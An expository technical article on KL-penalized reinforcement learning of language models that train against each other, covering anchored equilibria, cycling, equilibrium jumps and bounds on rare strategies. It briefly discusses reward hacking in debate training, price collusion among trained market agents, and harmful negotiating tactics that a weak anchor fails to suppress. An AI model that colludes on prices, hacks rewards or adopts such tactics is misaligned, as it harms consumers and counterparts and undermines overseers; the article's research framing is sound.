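# What happens when several KL-anchored language models learn against each other

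## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty when other models are learning too

A language model assigns a probability to every reply it could give to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this assignment is called a *policy*, written π, and π(a) is the probability of reply a. Developers first train a model to predict text, and many then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning. The model samples replies, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and an update makes high-reward replies more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a fixed *reference policy* ρ, usually the model as it stood when fine-tuning began. This penalty anchors the model to ρ and is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies.

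In the simplest case, one model learns alone under a fixed scoring rule, but some training now involves several learners. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a model to play both sides of a debate. A generator solves a mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model judges. Tran and Yu (*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, 2026) trained small language models to set prices and to trade against copies of themselves or scripted rivals. When there are several learners, each is part of the environment in which the others learn, and training becomes a game in the game-theoretic sense.

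### The penalty and its solution

The KL divergence from π to ρ is the average, over replies drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(a)/ρ(a):

KL(π‖ρ) = Σₐ π(a) · log[π(a)/ρ(a)]

Suppose a negotiating model has only two replies, "accept" and "hold out". The reference ρ accepts with probability 0.8 and holds out with probability 0.2. If training moves the model's policy π to 50/50, the divergence KL(π‖ρ) is 0.5·log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223. If training reverses the reference probabilities, to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.832. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, and it is infinite if π gives positive probability to a reply that has zero probability under ρ. The order of the policies also matters, since KL(ρ‖π) for the 50/50 policy is 0.193, not 0.223.

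Write q(a) for the expected reward of reply a. The KL-penalized objective is

J(π) = E[q(a)] − β · KL(π‖ρ)

where the expectation runs over replies drawn from π, and β > 0 is the *anchor strength*. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list the usual reasons for the penalty: it counters drift away from normal language, over-optimization of an imperfect reward, and the loss of earlier abilities.

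For a single learner with unchanging rewards, the best policy has an exact formula. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

q(a) − β·[log π(a) − log ρ(a) + 1] + λ = 0

Hence log π(a) equals log ρ(a) + q(a)/β plus a constant that is the same for every reply. Exponentiate, choose the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, and the result is

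π*(a) = ρ(a) · exp(q(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σₐ ρ(a) · exp(q(a)/β)

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an identity that proves this is the maximum: J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero at π* and negative everywhere else. The derivative alone does not prove that this is the maximum.

Suppose the negotiator's counterpart always gives way, so that holding out earns 1 and accepting earns 0. With β = 10, the best policy holds out 22% of the time, barely more than the reference. This rises to 40% with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and 99.98% with β = 0.1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as an update of beliefs, with ρ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Any reply that has some probability under ρ keeps some probability after the update, however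 strong the evidence. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the reward and β enter the formula only through their ratio. A β of 0.1 with rewards between 0 and 1 anchors the policy exactly as strongly as a β of 1 with rewards between 0 and 10, so a value of β from one experiment means little in another without the reward scale.

Real training runs only approximate the objective behind the formula for π*, and may optimize a somewhat different one. A model has too many possible replies for anyone to compute the divergence exactly, so programmers estimate it from samples. They can either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss that the optimizer differentiates. Shah and colleagues show that the simplest estimator, the log-ratio itself, gives the correct gradient when used in the reward, but its gradient averages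 to zero when used in the loss. A run with a positive β can therefore have, on average, no anchor. The popular algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each reply against other replies to the same prompt) puts a different estimator in the loss, and its gradient is also biased.

### When the reward depends on another learner

Now let the counterpart learn as well. Holding out earns 1 if the counterpart accepts and −1 if it holds out too, while accepting always earns 0. If the counterpart holds out with probability y, the expected reward for holding out is (1 − y) − y = 1 − 2y. In general, player 1's expected reward for reply a is

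q₁(a) = Σ_b π₂(b) · r₁(a, b)

where r₁(a, b) is player 1's reward when player 2 answers b. The other player's policy now sits inside the formula for π*. With β = 0.5 and a counterpart that holds out 20% of the time, the negotiator's best anchored policy is to hold out 45% of the time. Once the counterpart has learned to hold out 80% of the time, the best policy is 7%. The negotiator's reference, β and reward table are all what they were before.

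*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that an environment with fixed rules can still seem to change from each learner's perspective, because the same action in the same situation brings different results as the other learners update. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning call this *non-stationarity*. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, the critic and generator even share one set of weights, so an update that improves the critic also changes the generator.

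The natural resting point for such a process is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can raise its expected reward by changing only its own policy. When each player's objective also includes its KL penalty, the equilibrium is called an *anchored equilibrium*, or a *quantal response equilibrium* if the reference policy is uniform. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, formulate this setting for any number of players, each with its own reward and reference policy.

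### Zero-sum, potential and general-sum games

How hard it is to reach an equilibrium depends heavily on how the players' rewards relate. Each cell in the tables below lists the row player's reward first and the column player's second.

In a *zero-sum game* one player's gain is the other's loss. The standard small example is matching pennies, in which the row player wants to match and the column player wants to differ:

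| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Right** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pair of deterministic choices is an equilibrium, because one player would always rather switch. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random, 50/50. Debate is similar. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, the generator's reward is r, the fraction of the judge's votes it wins, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. These rewards sum to 1 instead of 0, but adding a constant to a player's rewards doesn't change its choices, so the equilibria are the same as in a zero-sum game.

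A *potential game* has one common function, the potential, that tracks every player's incentives: when a player changes its policy, its own reward changes by as much as the potential does. Pure coordination is the clearest case. Two agents must save a file in the same format, and format A is better for both:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Format A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Format B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

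Here the shared reward is the potential. Any policy pair that maximizes it is a Nash equilibrium, so ordinary optimization can be used to search for one. But both agents choosing B is also an equilibrium, and neither agent gains by switching alone. Chen and Zhang work with a looser class of games, in which the change in the potential may differ from a player's gain by up to α. Every finite game belongs to that class for a large enough α, so membership is informative only when α is small.

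A *general-sum game* carries no restriction on how the rewards relate. Two firms that each choose a high or a low price give an example:

| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| **High price** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Low price** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cutting the price earns a firm 1 more whatever the rival does, so in a single round the only Nash equilibrium is for both to price low, although both would earn more at the high price. Played once, this general-sum game is also a potential game, with the number of firms that price low as the potential. But firms meet repeatedly, so a pricing policy can depend on what the rival did before. General-sum games as a class have no shortcut like the potential. Finding a Nash equilibrium in them is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for PPAD-complete problems.

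### The anchor and the proximal term

Most training recipes contain another restraint that readers easily mistake for the anchor. A *proximal term* keeps each update close to the previous policy. The reference plays no part in it. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, study an update for zero-sum games that contains both restraints, which makes the difference easy to see. In the notation used above, the next policy maximizes

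E[qₜ(a)] − β · KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π‖πₜ)

Here πₜ is the current policy, qₜ holds the current expected rewards, and η is the *step size*. The reference ρ stays where it is for the whole of training, while πₜ moves along with the learner. The solution is

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(βη) · exp(η·qₜ(a))]^(1/(1+βη))

Without the anchor (β = 0), each update multiplies πₜ(a) by exp(η·qₜ(a)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the earlier example of the negotiator whose counterpart always gives way, with η = 0.1, 100 such updates raise the probability of holding out from 20% to 99.98%, and more updates push it closer to certainty. A smaller step size only delays this. With β = 0.5, 100 updates raise the probability to about 65%, where it stays.

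With fixed rewards, after t updates an unanchored learner that starts at ρ has exactly the policy that an anchor of strength β = 1/(ηt) would produce. A short experiment without an anchor can therefore be mistaken for an anchored one, and the difference shows only with longer training.

Language-model training usually takes its proximal term from PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which in its common form clips instead of penalizing. PPO compares each sampled token's new probability with its old one. Once the ratio leaves a band around 1, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that the reward favours, clipping removes the incentive to push it further, as *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. In an example from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before clipping sets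 in. But the band then re-centres on the new policy, so twenty-five such rises in a row would take the token from 0.01 to about 0.95. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) stresses that clipping bounds neither the single step nor the cumulative drift.

Part of the confusion arises because "KL penalty" can mean either an anchor to a reference model or a proximal term, so one has to check what the divergence is measured from. One version of PPO has a KL penalty with a coefficient β, but *KLip-PPO* (2026) writes it as a divergence from the previous policy, which makes it a proximal term. The original form of GRPO has both restraints, with clipping around the old policy and a KL penalty toward a reference. In the GRPO baseline of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, the penalty is measured from the policy that generated the latest batch, because those models train from scratch and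 have no separate reference. Some iterative versions of GRPO repeatedly reset the reference to the current policy, which makes the anchor behave increasingly like a proximal term.

Many recent recipes keep the clipping but drop the anchor. *DAPO* does so on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, calls the omission common practice and reports that it neither destabilized training nor led to over-optimization. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the anchor because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two graphics processors. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), however, keeps a KL term and corrects its estimator. The case for dropping the anchor rests on models that learn alone, mostly against fixed answer checkers, so it is little guide to what happens when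 the opponent is also learning. The market agents of Tran and Yu have no anchor either, so theorems about anchored players do not apply to them directly.

### Cycling and collusion

Such learners could fail to settle on a harmless equilibrium in two ways. The first is *cycling*, in which policies keep returning near earlier ones without settling. In matching pennies, for example, if the row player leans Left, the column player gains by moving Right. The row player then gains by following to the Right, the column player gains by moving back to the Left, and the cycle repeats. The average policies over a full cycle can be close to the 50/50 equilibrium even though the current policies never are. This matters because developers normally deploy a current policy, not an average. Sokota and colleagues note that plain gradient updates in zero-sum games, with no anchor, diverge or cycle at any positive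 step size, so taking smaller steps does not make them converge.

*Collusion* can arise when learning does settle. Suppose both firms in the pricing table price high, round after round. Prices or profits near the monopoly level are a *cartel-like outcome*, however they came about. The outcome is collusion only if it lasts because a firm that deviates is punished and so does not gain. If a rival answers one price cut with low prices from then on, the firm that cut gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round. If the rival would have kept pricing high regardless, there is no punishment, and the high prices need another explanation. We can't tell the two cases apart from observed prices, so Tran and Yu copy a running market and force one firm to cut its price in the copy. If both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next period,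 and a rival with a fixed habit stays at 1.81.

An anchor could affect both problems, but in different ways. In matching pennies, it pulls each player back toward a fixed policy, which counteracts cycling. In repeated pricing, it penalizes any departure from the reference policy, whatever that policy does. If the reference seldom responds to a price cut, the penalty makes it harder to learn to punish one. If the reference already sets high prices, the anchor may keep prices high without punishment. The question is whether anchoring makes these interactions settle or still leaves room for cycles and collusion.

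## Theory: the equilibria of anchored players

Economists had an equilibrium concept for players who randomize in favour of better actions long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced the exact best responses of standard game theory with statistical ones. A player chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and assumes that the others do so too. A *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE) is a fixed point of this process, in which every player's choice probabilities are the noisy response to everyone else's. In the usual "logit" version, player i's policy is

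πᵢ(a) = exp(qᵢ(a)/β) / Σ_b exp(qᵢ(b)/β)

where qᵢ(a) is the expected reward of reply a against the other players' policies, and β measures the noise. If a player has two replies and one is worth 1 more than the other, the better reply gets probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.2. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, stress that costly errors are rarer than cheap ones in such a model, which is why it fits laboratory data on human players better than exact maximization does.

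A trained model's randomness can be a best response rather than an error if its reward includes an entropy bonus. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) restates the result that a set of policies is a QRE if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the same game with a bonus β·H(πᵢ) added to each player's reward. The entropy H(π) = −Σₐ π(a)·log π(a) is largest for the uniform policy.

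### An anchor is an entropy bonus plus a payoff

Expanding the logarithm in the KL penalty splits it into two parts:

−β·KL(π‖ρ) = β·H(π) + Σₐ π(a)·β·log ρ(a)

The first part is the entropy bonus. The second is an average over replies drawn from π, so it has the same form as an expected reward. An anchored player is therefore a QRE player who receives an extra payoff of β·log ρ(a) whenever it gives reply a, whatever the others do. For the negotiator from the previous section, whose reference accepts with probability 0.8, an anchor of β = 0.5 adds −0.11 to accepting and −0.80 to holding out, and only the difference of 0.69 affects its choice.

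Results about QRE in arbitrary finite games therefore carry over to any reference with *full support*, meaning one that gives every reply a positive probability. If ρ(a) were zero, the extra payoff would be minus infinity. Language models normally satisfy this condition because their output layer gives every token a positive probability, but a sampling rule that cuts off unlikely tokens breaks it. McKelvey and Palfrey's existence theorem carries over, so every finite game has at least one anchored equilibrium. This follows because the formula maps any set of policies continuously to another set of policies, and such a map must have a fixed point. As β goes to zero, the extra payoffs vanish too, and the equilibria approach Nash equilibria of the original game.

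The identity also determines how much the theory can predict. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that QRE can fit any behaviour in any game if the analyst may freely choose the distribution of the players' payoff disturbances. Goeree and colleagues reply that the standard assumption of independent, identically distributed disturbances removes this freedom. Anchored players raise the same difficulty. Any policies that give every reply some probability become an anchored equilibrium if each player's reference is proportional to π(a)·exp(−q(a)/β), so a theory with an unknown reference would rule out almost nothing. But with a language model, researchers can read the reference's log-probabilities directly, so they have nothing left to fit.

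### Zero-sum games have one anchored equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, the anchored equilibrium is unique for every β above zero. The proof is short. Let

F(π₁, π₂) = E[r₁] − β·KL(π₁‖ρ₁) + β·KL(π₂‖ρ₂)

Player 1 wants F high and player 2 wants it low, since neither player's choice is affected by a penalty that only the other one pays. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) were both equilibria. Since neither player can gain by switching,

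F(x, y) ≤ F(x, y′) ≤ F(x′, y′) ≤ F(x′, y) ≤ F(x, y)

The chain begins and ends with the same value, so all its values are equal, and x and x′ are both best responses to y. But the KL penalty is strictly convex, so if x and x′ differed, an equal mixture of them would have a penalty below the average of theirs and would do better against y than either. Hence x = x′, and the same argument gives y = y′.

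Sokota and colleagues derive uniqueness from a more general inequality and note that it also holds for non-uniform references. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), which treats alignment as a zero-sum game, also proves uniqueness when both players' penalties are strictly positive. If one player has no penalty, ties between its replies can leave several equilibria. Uniqueness extends to networks of players whose rewards sum to zero overall. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) notes that such a network can have several Nash equilibria but only one QRE at any positive β.

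Matching pennies, in which the row player wants to match, shows where the equilibrium lies. Let the row player's reference choose heads with probability 0.8 and the column player's with probability 0.5. If x and y are their trained probabilities of heads, the equilibrium conditions are

log[x/(1−x)] = log 4 + (4y − 2)/β

log[y/(1−y)] = −(4x − 2)/β

The term log 4 is the row player's habit, the log-odds of its reference. Solving the two equations gives:

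| β | Row plays heads (x) | Column plays heads (y) | Row could gain | Column could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.334 | 0.448 | 0.231 |
| 0.1 | 0.503 | 0.466 | 0.069 | 0.006 |

The last two columns give each player's exploitability, which is how much it would gain, ignoring the penalty, by switching to its best response. At β = 1 the row player still favours heads, the column player avoids heads to exploit this, and the row player loses about 0.115 per round on average. At β = 0.1 both players' strategies are close to the 50/50 Nash equilibrium.

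The row player's habit disappears because the column player learns to punish it. A weak penalty alone would not have removed it. Against a column player fixed at 50/50, heads and tails earn the row player the same, so it would stay at 0.8 however small β was. When both players learn and β is small, the habit shows mostly in the column player's policy. The column player must play heads just rarely enough to cancel the row player's pull toward heads, so y is about β·(log 4)/4 below one half, while x is only about β²·(log 4)/4 above it. An evaluator who looked only at the policy with the biased reference would miss most of the bias.

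### How strong an anchor guarantees uniqueness elsewhere

In general-sum games, uniqueness depends on the size of β relative to how much the players affect one another. Hussain and colleagues measure this influence by δ, the most that one opponent's change of action can change a player's reward for a fixed action of its own. With N players, they prove that there is exactly one QRE if every player's noise level satisfies

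β > δ·(N − 1)

The condition doesn't depend on the number of actions, which matters for language models because they have an astronomical number of possible replies. It does become stricter as the number of players grows. If each of four opponents can change a player's reward by 1, the condition requires β > 4.

The reference policy has no effect on this threshold. The identity replaces each reward rᵢ(a, others) with rᵢ(a, others) + β·log ρᵢ(a). Because δ is defined by the difference between two rewards for the same action a under different behaviour by an opponent, the added term cancels. Whether the guarantee holds therefore depends on β and not on ρ, though ρ still affects where the equilibrium lies. Above the threshold, two developers who start from very different base models will each face a game with one equilibrium, but the two equilibria will differ.

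If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one opponent can swing them over the whole range, two players need β > 1, which is 25 to 50 times the nonzero coefficients in the published work cited here. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used a KL coefficient of 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Shao and colleagues (2024) used 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO. Recipes such as DAPO and Olmo 3 use zero. The comparison is only rough, because all of these runs trained a single model and their reward scales differ. GRPO, for instance, divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of replies. If half the replies in a group pass a pass/fail test, this doubles the gap between passing and failing, so a β of 0.04 acts like 0.02 on the original scale.

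Raising β that far would defeat the purpose of training. Under the formula for π*, when rewards span a range of 1, training can change the odds between any two replies by a factor of at most exp(1/β). At β = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so a reply that the reference gives once for every hundred times it gives some alternative could rise to at most 2.7 times for every hundred, however much better it was. So when players affect one another strongly, the guarantee mainly covers models that training has barely changed. Hussain and colleagues found a related drawback in 35 random games with five or seven players, where total reward generally fell as they raised the noise level.

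The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and sometimes it is far too strict. In the one-round pricing game of the previous section, a rival's choice changes a firm's reward by 3, so the guarantee starts at β = 3. But cutting the price earns 1 more whatever the rival does, so neither firm's anchored response depends on the other's policy, and the equilibrium is unique at every β. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) proves a less conservative condition for games in which rewards add up over pairs of players. A change in the expected rewards moves the logit response by at most half the size of that change divided by β, which is half the bound used in earlier proofs. If the rewards in turn respond weakly enough to the policies, each round of mutual adjustment would bring any two equilibria closer together. Equilibria don't move under adjustment, so there can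 be only one. The log ρ terms are constants and cancel here too. For two players the condition becomes β > ‖W‖/2, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the reward table can magnify a change in the opponent's policy.

Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, studied typical games instead of the worst case. They drew reward tables at random and calculated the noise level above which learning has a single resting point, and so a predictable outcome. This level rises with the number of players and with the alignment of their rewards. For many players, it is roughly twice as high in games with identical rewards as in zero-sum games of the same size.

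### Coordination: both conventions can survive

Pure coordination shows why. Two agents choose between conventions A and B and earn 1 each if they match, 0 otherwise. If x and y are their probabilities of choosing A, and both references choose A with probability ρ, then

log[x/(1−x)] = log[ρ/(1−ρ)] + (2y − 1)/β

and the same holds with x and y exchanged. Each agent leans further toward A the more its partner does, so in equilibrium the two probabilities must be equal. (If x were larger than y, the second agent would face the partner that leans more toward A and would have to lean more itself.)

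With uniform references (ρ = 0.5), choosing at random is always an equilibrium, because neither convention is then better. If one agent leans toward A by a small amount ε, the other's best response is to lean by ε/(2β). When β is above 0.5, each response is smaller than the lean that prompted it, and random choice is the only equilibrium. When β is below 0.5, the leans grow until they level off, because probabilities are bounded, and two further equilibria appear. At β = 0.45, the agents choose A with probability 0.76 in one and 0.24 in the other. At β = 0.25, the probabilities are 0.979 and 0.021. The exact boundary of 0.5 matches Wang's condition, while Hussain and colleagues' condition guarantees uniqueness only when β is above 1.

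Next, let both references lean toward A, with ρ = 0.6. At β = 0.25 there are again three equilibria, in which the agents choose A with probability 0.987, 0.397 or 0.035. The middle one is unstable, because any small departure from it grows. Agents that start at their references start above the middle equilibrium, so they move toward A. If both switch to their anchored best response at each step, their probability of choosing A rises from 0.60 to 0.77, 0.93 and 0.98, and settles at 0.987. Two agents that already use convention B would stay near 0.035, even though both references favour A and the rewards favour neither.

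A stronger lean toward A only slowly shrinks the range of β in which B is an equilibrium. B stops being an equilibrium at about β = 0.34 with references at 0.6, at 0.18 with references at 0.9, and at 0.09 with references at 0.999. At the published coefficients of 0.02 and 0.04, B would remain an equilibrium of this game even if the base models chose A 999 times in 1,000. The reference matters here mainly as the starting point of training. A developer who predicts the convention from ρ and β without knowing where training began may get it wrong.

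Theorems about finding anchored equilibria often don't determine which equilibrium is found. In *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, Chen and Zhang (2026) estimate the rewards of a many-player game from logged data and compute an anchored equilibrium of the estimated game. They then bound how much any player could gain by deviating from it in the true game, with penalties included. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n records, faster than the usual 1/√n. But it applies to whichever equilibrium the computation returns, so in the coordination game it would hold for either convention. The bound also contains the factor exp(N/β), where N is the number of players. For two players this is about 7 at β = 1 and almost 500 million at β = 0.1, so the amount of data required becomes prohibitive at the values of β that developers use. The teamwork method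 *DICE* (2026) starts from the same problem of choosing among equilibria.

### Jumps between equilibria

Developers may change β during training, for example by starting with a strong anchor and weakening it later. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies the effect of such schedules in two-player coordination games, with the uniform policy as the anchor. The equilibria usually shift smoothly as β changes, but at certain values a stable equilibrium merges with an unstable one and both disappear (a *saddle-node bifurcation*). Agents at that stable equilibrium must then move to a remaining one, which may be far away.

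One of their examples is the stag hunt, in which hunting a stag pays best but only if both players do it:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Suppose two agents with uniform references are at the stag equilibrium of a stag hunt and raise β together. At β = 0.35 they still choose stag with probability 0.88. At about β = 0.363 that probability has fallen to 0.82, and the equilibrium disappears. In the only remaining equilibrium, they choose stag with probability about 0.02. Lowering β again doesn't return them to stag, because the hare equilibrium persists down to β = 0. The outcome therefore depends on the history of β, not only on its final value.

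Leonardos and Piliouras prove that this happens whenever the players' interests are aligned in a particular sense. If even one player explores enough and then stops, play ends at the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium in which both players choose the action with the higher expected reward against a partner who chooses 50/50. Against such a partner, stag earns 1.5 and hare 1.75, so play moves to hare, although both players would earn twice as much if they both chose stag. In other games the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the better one, and exploration helps. Depending on the game, a spell of exploration can multiply or divide every player's final reward by an arbitrarily large factor. When the players prefer different conventions, the result depends on when and how much each one explores.

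Their result concerns noise around the uniform policy. With a KL anchor, a large β pulls the agents to ρ instead, and this can reverse the selection. In a symmetric game with two actions and a shared reference, the selected action is the better reply to a partner who plays ρ, rather than to the 50/50 partner used to define risk dominance. If that action is A, agents who start at ρ choose A more often than ρ does, and they continue to do so as they adjust to one another, whatever β is. Lowering β from a very high value therefore leads them to A. In the stag hunt, stag is the better reply to any partner who chooses it more than 60% of the time. If both references choose stag 70% of the time, the hare equilibrium disappears when β rises above about 0.45. Agents who were playing hare then jump to stag and stay there when β falls again. If the base model chooses stag less than 60% of the time,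 the same schedule for β can move agents from stag to hare.

A game with only one Nash equilibrium can still have several anchored equilibria. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) shows this at intermediate noise levels for games such as the prisoner's dilemma, whose only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. So a developer can't rule out jumps by checking that the game without the penalty has only one Nash equilibrium.

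### Unclaimed gains from rare strategies

An anchored equilibrium is stable only if the players' payoffs include the KL penalty. Without the penalty, some player could usually gain by switching to a better strategy, and the size of the gain depends on how unlikely that strategy is under the reference model.

For a language model, a strategy such as "threaten to walk away" is a large set S of possible replies. Let m be the total probability that the reference gives to this set. Suppose a player abandoned its equilibrium policy π* and always used the strategy, wording it as the reference would. Its new policy σ is the reference restricted to S, with each probability divided by m. Every reply in S is now 1/m times as likely as under ρ, so KL(σ‖ρ) = log(1/m). Since π* is the best policy once the penalty counts,

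E_σ[q] − β·log(1/m) ≤ E_π*[q] − β·KL(π*‖ρ)

The KL term on the right can't be negative, so dropping it with its minus sign only weakens the inequality. Rearranging gives

E_σ[q] − E_π*[q] ≤ β·log(1/m)

The left side is how much more reward the player would get by always using the strategy, with the other players' policies held fixed. It is at most β·log(1/m). The inequality requires only that each player's policy is its best anchored response, so it holds in every type of game and at every anchored equilibrium.

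With a uniform reference over n actions, each single action has m = 1/n, and no player can gain more than β·log n. This is the usual sense in which a QRE is an approximate Nash equilibrium, and *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) bases its algorithm on it. A uniform reference would be useless for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 500 tokens, log n is about 5,760, so even at β = 0.001 the limit would be 5.8, while rewards lie between 0 and 1. A pretrained reference concentrates its probability on sensible replies, so the limit is small for familiar strategies and large only for strange ones.

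If the reference uses a strategy once in a million replies, then m = 10⁻⁶ and log(1/m) = 13.8. For such a strategy, the table shows the limit at several anchor strengths. It also includes one worked case, in which the strategy earns 0.5 more than every other reply and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| β | Upper limit on the unclaimed gain | How often the equilibrium uses the strategy | Gain left unclaimed in this case |
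|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.015% | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 21% | 0.39 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 99.999% | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | about 100% | 0 |

At β = 0.1 the limit exceeds the range of rewards, so it gives no guarantee. At β = 0.02 the anchor no longer holds the strategy back. The change between these regimes is abrupt because the formula is exponential in the reward. The strategy's probability reaches one half when its advantage is roughly β·log(1/m). The unclaimed gain stays below the limit but can come fairly close to it. With m = 10⁻⁶, the limit is 13.8β, and an advantage of 11.5β leaves about 10.5β unclaimed.

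A KL penalty gives only limited protection against a harmful tactic that the base model rarely uses. To become the main tactic, it needs a reward advantage over the alternatives of about β·log(1/m), where m is the probability that the base model uses it, and this threshold grows slowly as m shrinks. At β = 0.02, a tactic that the base model uses once in a million replies needs an advantage of about 0.28, just twice what a tactic used once in a thousand needs.

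The limit on the unclaimed gain can be much larger in longer interactions. If a strategy requires an unusual move on every turn, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Ten moves that the reference makes 1% of the time each give m = 10⁻²⁰ and log(1/m) = 46. The limit over the whole conversation is then 0.92 at β = 0.02 and 4.6 at β = 0.1. The penalty is much smaller for a strategy that needs one unusual opening and then continues normally than for one that stays unusual throughout.

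These are properties of the equilibrium, which training may not reach. A strategy with m = 10⁻⁶ has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 100,000 replies sampled from the reference, and training can't reinforce a reply that is never sampled. A strategy can therefore be missing because the anchor's penalty outweighed its reward or because the model never sampled it, and lowering β addresses only the first cause.

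The anchor holds back useful strategies in the same way as harmful ones. Suppose only one kind of objection would expose a false solution in a debate, and the critic's reference raises it once in a million replies. Even if this objection turned a certain loss into a certain win, a critic anchored at β = 0.1 would raise it in only about 2% of debates at equilibrium. An opponent or a user without an anchor could use it every time.

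## Theory: when anchored learning converges and when it cycles

An anchored equilibrium predicts the outcome of training only if the learners reach it. Without an anchor, learners often fail to reach an equilibrium, even in very simple games. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved this in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* for a large family of methods called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total of the reward that each action would have earned so far, and plays the policy that maximizes this total minus a fixed regularizer, such as the negative entropy. The totals grow with time t while the regularizer stays fixed, so the regularizer acts like an anchor whose strength falls as 1/t.

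Their theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with an *interior* equilibrium, in which both players use every action. From almost every starting point, the policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, a property called *Poincaré recurrence*. Only the policies' averages over time approach equilibrium.

Matching pennies shows the mechanism. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose heads. With the entropy regularizer and continuous learning, the product x(1−x)·y(1−y) stays constant. If the row player starts at 0.8 and the column player at 0.5, the product is 0.04, so whenever the row player passes through 0.5, the column player is at 0.2 or 0.8. The two policies circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. In larger games, the conserved quantity is the sum of the KL divergences from the equilibrium policies to the current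 ones. The proof also uses the fact that the learning rule preserves volume. A cloud of starting points, plotted by the differences between running totals, can change shape but can't shrink to a point.

If a zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually drop the actions that appear in no equilibrium and keep moving among the rest. They are sure to settle only when the game has a single, deterministic equilibrium. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extended the recurrence result to sequential games with hidden information, such as poker.

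### What the anchor changes

Let D be the sum over players of KL(πᵢ*‖πᵢ), the distance from the anchored equilibrium π* to the current policies. If learning is continuous and each player has an anchor of strength β, then

dD/dt = G − β · Σᵢ [KL(πᵢ*‖πᵢ) + KL(πᵢ‖πᵢ*)]

G = Σᵢ Σₐ [πᵢ(a) − πᵢ*(a)] · [qᵢ(a) − qᵢ*(a)]

Here qᵢ(a) is the expected reward of action a against the others' current policies, and qᵢ*(a) is its expected reward against their equilibrium policies. G measures whether the players' departures from equilibrium reinforce one another. In a two-player zero-sum game, G is zero because one player loses whatever the other gains from the combined departures. D therefore stays constant without an anchor, which is the recurrence result again. With an anchor, D shrinks at least as fast as exp(−βt) for any β > 0.

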